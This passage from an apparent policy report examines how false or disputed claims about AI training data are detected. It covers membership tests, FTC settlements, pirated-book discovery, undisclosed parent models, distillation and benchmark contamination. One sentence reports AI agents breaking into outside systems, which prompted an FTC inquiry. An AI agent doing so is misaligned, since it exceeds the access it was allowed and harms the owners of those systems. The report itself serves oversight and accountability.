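A negative result is weak evidence that a developer left a text out of the training data. Suppose a verifier thinks it equally likely that the developer did or didn't use an article. The main Olmo test flags 3.8 percent of texts that were in the training data and 1 percent of texts that weren't. If it doesn't flag the article, the probability that the developer used it falls only from 50 to 49.3 percent. The test works better on repeated text, flagging 79 percent of papers that appeared eight times in the training data. If the verifier were testing for that much repetition, a negative result would lower the probability from 50 to about 18 percent.

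Pooling doesn't remove the difficulty, because a developer may have used only part of an archive. In the example with 5,000 documents in each set, z was 5. If the developer had used only one in ten of the suspect documents, the average shift would be 0.01 standard deviations and z would be 0.5, which could easily occur by chance.

Several ordinary steps in training weaken the signal even if the developer has nothing to hide:

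- **Removing duplicates.** Duan and colleagues found that membership tests did worse on models whose developers had removed repeated texts.
- **Rewording.** When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a member, the tests often classified it as a non-member, with more confidence than they did real non-members.
- **Changes of format.** In the Olmo experiment, the researchers inserted scientific papers as source files and then tested text taken from the PDFs. The effect was about a third as large.
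- **Later training.** Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end of that stage.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning weakened the effect less. After the full official recipe for turning the Olmo model into a chatbot, 89 percent of the average effect remained. But the effect shifted between documents, so a document that stood out before these stages often didn't afterwards.

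A company's output filters can hide evidence of the training data by blocking long quotations and withholding token probabilities, but they don't change the model's weights. A failed attempt to extract training text may therefore reflect the filters rather than the training data. A regulator with access to the weights could run the same tests without the filters.

The developer could make a negative result more informative by helping to measure the test's sensitivity. Before training, a verifier could give the developer 100 random texts to insert at known points in the run. If the test later found 95 of them but no trace of a publisher's archive, the training data probably did not contain the archive in the same form and number of copies as the inserted texts. The result would not rule out a paraphrased archive, and it would be reliable only if the developer gave the inserted texts no special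 treatment.

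## Training claims that proved false or are disputed

Regulators, opposing lawyers, employees and curious users exposed most of the known false training claims, usually without replaying a training run or checking a cryptographic proof. The facts are better established in some cases than in others. Some developers settled charges brought by a regulator, some admitted what they had done, and the rest deny the accusations or have never had to answer them in court.

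### Charges by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, brought a case against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face-recognition software unlocks home security systems. For years the company advertised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" on its website. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had trained on images of about 100,000 people and used software to make several variants of each image.

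The FTC charged IntelliVision over the number of people whose faces it claimed to have used in training, rather than the number of images. Twenty variants for each of 100,000 people would give two million images, so the website's mention of training on "millions of images" may have been true. The complaint gives no source for the figure of 100,000. For the software's accuracy, the FTC relied on public tests by a federal standards institute, in which IntelliVision ranked outside the top 100 on one measure.

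IntelliVision settled, and the FTC announced that its commissioners had approved the final order 5–0. The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) sets out the terms. For 20 years, the company may not misrepresent the software's accuracy, its performance across ethnic groups or its ability to detect a photo held up to the camera. It must also record how many people appear in its *test* images. The listed prohibitions don't mention the size of the training data, although the general law against deception still covers claims about it.

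Workado sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text. It advertised 98 percent accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traces the tool to a free model that students in Norway made for an undergraduate thesis and trained on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado did not build the model or train it further.

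The students' test results were online the whole time. The model was right at most 74.5 percent of the time on a mix of human and AI text from outside academia, and it recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. A customer paying $49 a month for the tool could have found these results only by knowing which model it used.

The FTC described the false training claim in detail but charged Workado only over its accuracy figure. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. It must now have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its products work, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file four annual compliance reports with the FTC.

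The third company, Everalbum, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In 2018 and 2019 it told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not switch it off. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its own recognition technology, and used some of that technology in services for business customers. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

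Everalbum settled too. The three cases come closer to official findings than any other known case, but none went to trial, so no court has tested the evidence. In a complaint, the FTC states only what it has "reason to believe".

### Deleting the model

The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from them, and any models it had developed with them. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep most of the benefit of training on them, because training had already changed the models' weights. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called model deletion an "important course correction" from earlier settlements, according to JOLT Digest.

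The remedy came up again in a case that began in 2014, when the dating site OkCupid gave another company access to nearly three million user photos. OkCupid's privacy policy limited such sharing to certain partners, and this company was not one of them. According to the FTC, OkCupid's founders had invested in the company. When a news story revealed the transfer, OkCupid told the media and its users that it was not involved with the company. The FTC had to go to court to get the information it had demanded from OkCupid.

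OkCupid and its affiliate Match settled in March 2026. They agreed not to misrepresent how they handle personal data and paid no penalty. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai, the face-recognition company that received OkCupid users' photos, of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them.

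That certificate is another exclusion claim. The weights of a face-recognition model fit on a memory stick, so inspecting a company's servers cannot confirm that no copy survives. Models already fine-tuned or distilled from the deleted one might also remain in use. Deletion also becomes harder to justify as models grow. Everalbum built its models largely from the disputed faces, but a judge would hesitate to order the destruction of a frontier model if only a fraction of a percent of its training data came from an undeclared source.

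### Adobe's "commercially safe" images

When Adobe released its image generator Firefly in 2023, it said it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of licensed images. It called Firefly a "commercially safe" alternative to rivals such as Midjourney, which were trained on pictures collected from across the internet. Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that Firefly's training images included some that people had generated with Midjourney and similar tools and uploaded to Adobe Stock for sale.

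iMore's *The Firefly generative AI was fed Midjourney images to help it learn* quotes an Adobe employee who reportedly wrote that "we decided to include this content for the commercially released version". Adobe confirmed that about 5 percent of the training images were AI-generated. It said all of them had passed a "rigorous moderation process", according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training*.

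Adobe admits that it trained its image generator on Midjourney images, but whether it made a false claim depends on which of its statements is considered. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* finds that this contradicts Adobe's claim to train only on images that it has the rights to or that are in the public domain. Adobe's statement that it trained "mainly on Adobe Stock" was true, since the disputed images also came from Adobe Stock. An accredited verifier checking a sample of licences could have found every one in order.

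The law professor Rebecca Tushnet said Adobe didn't have to disclose its training data as long as it wasn't misleading consumers. She doubted that training on Midjourney images made Firefly less safe to use, but thought it undermined Adobe's claim to be different from its competitors (Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024)).

### Pirated books in court discovery

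In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial and question its staff under oath. This process, called discovery, gives authors who sue a developer access to its files, which training summaries don't provide. It has produced the best evidence so far about developers' use of pirated books.

Meta said it trained its Llama 3 models on data from publicly available sources. After a group of authors sued, Meta had to disclose internal emails suggesting that it had knowingly used Library Genesis (LibGen), a large collection of pirated books (Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025)). Meta argued that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright, and in June 2025 a judge agreed, based on the evidence in that case. The emails didn't strictly prove Meta's earlier statement false, because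 anyone can download books from LibGen, so it is in a sense a publicly available source.

Court documents showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million books from the pirate sites LibGen and PiLiMi, partly for use as training data, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The judge found the training itself lawful but let the authors pursue the piracy claims as a class action. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* reports that the company agreed to pay that sum and destroy the pirated copies. The payment is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic's deputy general counsel told Fortune that the settlement would resolve the authors' remaining "legacy" claims.

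The settlement also includes a new claim about what Anthropic left out of its models. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the authors, reports in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic certifies it used no LibGen or PiLiMi material in any commercial model. This is compatible with the court documents if Anthropic used the books only for research models, or kept them without training on them.

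An outsider would struggle to refute the certification. Researchers extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, but that doesn't show the model was trained on a pirated copy, because Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books, and the text would be the same. Although the public can't check the certification, it is more credible than a press release because Anthropic made it to opponents who had already obtained some of its internal documents.

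Discovery is a limited source of evidence. A plaintiff has to sue, survive early motions to dismiss and know what to ask for. Courts often keep trade secrets under seal, and a settlement can end the search before anyone has established which books went into which model.

### Undisclosed parent models

Descent claims have produced the most public embarrassments, because many developers release their weights and anyone can examine them.

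In May 2024, two Stanford students and a collaborator released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They said they had trained it for under $500 on top of Meta's Llama 3. Users noticed that its structure and configuration file matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University, with some of the names changed. ModelBest's team then tested Llama3-V on an ability it had never advertised in its own model, reading characters on ancient bamboo strips. Llama3-V could read them too, and made similar mistakes. This was evidence of copying because ModelBest had trained that ability on scans it had not published. The Stanford students apologised and withdrew the model, saying that their collaborator had written the code.

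The case of Reflection 70B is less settled. Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, released it in September 2024 as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 and called it the best open model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce its scores, and users who compared the weights concluded that it was based on the older Llama 3. Others found signs that the online version was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised for the confusion. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, later attributed some of the inflated scores to a programming error but denied that the online version had used Claude.

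Huawei denies that it built its Pangu Pro MoE model by further training another company's model. Days after Huawei published the weights in mid-2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI reported that patterns in them correlated unusually strongly with those in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei's laboratory replied that it had developed the model independently, though it had used some open-source code under licence. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on the Pangu team then alleged that colleagues had copied rival models. Nobody has publicly confirmed the writer's identity.

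A South Korean case shows why similarity scores need careful interpretation. The government was funding Upstage and other companies to build national models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, the head of a rival company accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open model from a model by China's Zhipu. His evidence was the similarity of one small group of weights that tend to look alike even in unrelated models. Upstage invited experts to a public session the next day and showed its training logs and checkpoints. The accuser apologised.

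A similar comparison correctly found that part of a model by Naver, another participant, closely matched its counterpart in Qwen 2.5. The part converts images into numbers. Naver acknowledged using it, but said that it was a standard component and that the rest of the model was its own. Later that month, the science ministry dropped Naver from the programme for failing the independence requirement. Upstage could clear itself within a day because it had kept its training record, and no test on the finished weights could have provided the same evidence.

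The coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without saying which existing model it was built on. A user found an internal model name in Cursor's traffic that referred to Kimi K2.5, an open model from China's Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was authorised.

Cursor said in its defence that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base did. That is nine times the level at which the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its developer. This would support calling Composer 2 Cursor's own work, but Cursor would still have to name the parent model in the public summary the EU requires.

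### Accusations of distillation

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it collected included some text that OpenAI's models had written. Both statements could be true if the text came from websites.

In February 2026, Anthropic published more specific accusations, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It based this on its own account and traffic records. Unlike a comparison of writing styles, such records can show that somebody collected Claude's answers, but they can't show that the answers were used for training. Outsiders can't inspect the records, and the allegations remain unresolved.

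### Test questions in the training data

Alibaba's Qwen team said it had removed mathematics training text that shared long strings of words with test questions. In 2025, researchers from Fudan University and elsewhere gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each question in MATH-500, a widely used test. The model completed the remaining words exactly for 54.6 percent of the questions, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model of similar size. The Qwen model completed none of the questions from a test published after its release.

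The later test makes it hard to argue that the model was simply good at guessing how mathematics questions end. It is strong evidence that the filter failed, so the scores of anyone who used this model to test new training methods on MATH-500 may be unreliable. The result doesn't show that the team lied, because the MATH questions had been on the web since 2021 in many copies and formats, and a filter built in good faith could have missed some.

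### How the cases came to light

| Developer or model | Disputed statement | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Number of faces | Regulator's investigation | Settled charge |
| Workado | Kinds of text | Regulator's investigation; test results published with the model | Charge over accuracy settled |
| Everalbum | Use of customers' photos | Regulator's investigation | Settled charge |
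| OkCupid and Clarifai | Sharing of users' photos | News story; regulator's demand | OkCupid settled; Clarifai not accused |
| Adobe Firefly | Source of images | Insider's message; journalists | Facts admitted, meaning disputed |
| Meta | "Publicly available" data | Court discovery | Use defended as fair use |
| Anthropic | No pirated books in commercial models | Court discovery on the downloads | Certified, not publicly checked |
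| Llama3-V | Parent model | Files in the release; outside test | Admitted |
| Reflection 70B | Parent model, scores | Outside tests | Partly admitted |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Parent model | Outside test; anonymous insider | Denied |
| Solar Open | Trained from scratch | Outside test | Accusation withdrawn |
| Naver | Trained from scratch | Outside test | Component admitted |
| Composer 2 | Parent model not named | Name left in traffic | Admitted |
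| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Distillation | Accusers' own records | Open allegation |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Test questions removed | Outside test | Filter failed; intent unknown |

As with the carbon-market frauds, the table includes only discovered cases, so it can't show how common false claims are. Six of the 15 cases concern a model's parent, probably because outsiders can compare public weights in an afternoon. Hardly any concern the training data of a closed model whose developer hasn't been sued. That could be because these developers are honest or because nobody can check their claims. The same ambiguity applies to compute, since the dispute over DeepSeek's figures ended without anyone proving them false.

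Developers are also more likely to appear in the table if they were careless, for example by leaving files unrenamed, leaving the old model name in the software or telling many employees. The known cases therefore probably make such deception look easier to detect than it is.

### What a false statement can cost

The FTC can act against a false training claim without an AI-specific law, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the agency's policy, a seller whose advertising has more than one reasonable meaning is liable if any of them is false. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, relied on this policy when he supported the IntelliVision charges as a commissioner (FTC). An ambiguous phrase such as "trained on licensed data" is therefore riskier in an advertisement than in a regulator's form.

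Section 5 doesn't let the FTC fine a company for a first offence, however, as Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* explains. A company faces a penalty only if it breaks a final order. In Workado's case, that penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. Model deletion can cost a company much more.

On 30 September 2026, a senior official confirmed an industry-wide FTC inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and others, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, and also requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies.

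Training data is not among the reported subjects, but companies make many of their training claims in marketing and privacy documents. A promise not to train on customers' conversations, for example, would raise the same question as Everalbum's promise about photos. The FTC also plans to question executives, who would find it harder to give vague answers than a press office would.

Securities law protects investors rather than customers. In October 2026, David Woodcock, enforcement director of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. His main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Under securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so there is no equivalent of the 5 percent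 threshold for emissions reports.

A few hundred thousand pirated novels could be material to investors even if they are a tiny share of the training data, because they can lead to a costly settlement like Anthropic's. A company that raised money by claiming to have built its own model could also get into trouble with the SEC if it had fine-tuned someone else's. The SEC has not announced a case of either kind. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) cites an earlier case in which two investment advisers paid $400,000 in total over false or misleading claims about their own use of AI.

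These penalties may not be enough to make honesty cheaper. Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $10 billion has trained on 200,000 pirated novels. If it lists them in its EU summary and authors then win $3,000 per book, it pays $600 million. If it hides them and someone finds out, it pays the same amount plus a fine of up to $300 million, which is 3 percent of its turnover. Even with the maximum fine, hiding them costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below two thirds. The calculation leaves out legal costs and reputational damage, and it assumes that authors would certainly sue and win after an honest disclosure.

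Raising the chance of discovery may be easier than raising the fines, and employees can do the most to raise it. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel for employees to report violations anonymously, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation by their employers. The main difficulty with anonymous reports, as with the Pangu letter, is that a reader can't tell a real engineer from an impostor. But an office with the power to demand records can ask the developer for the dataset or checkpoint that the writer describes.
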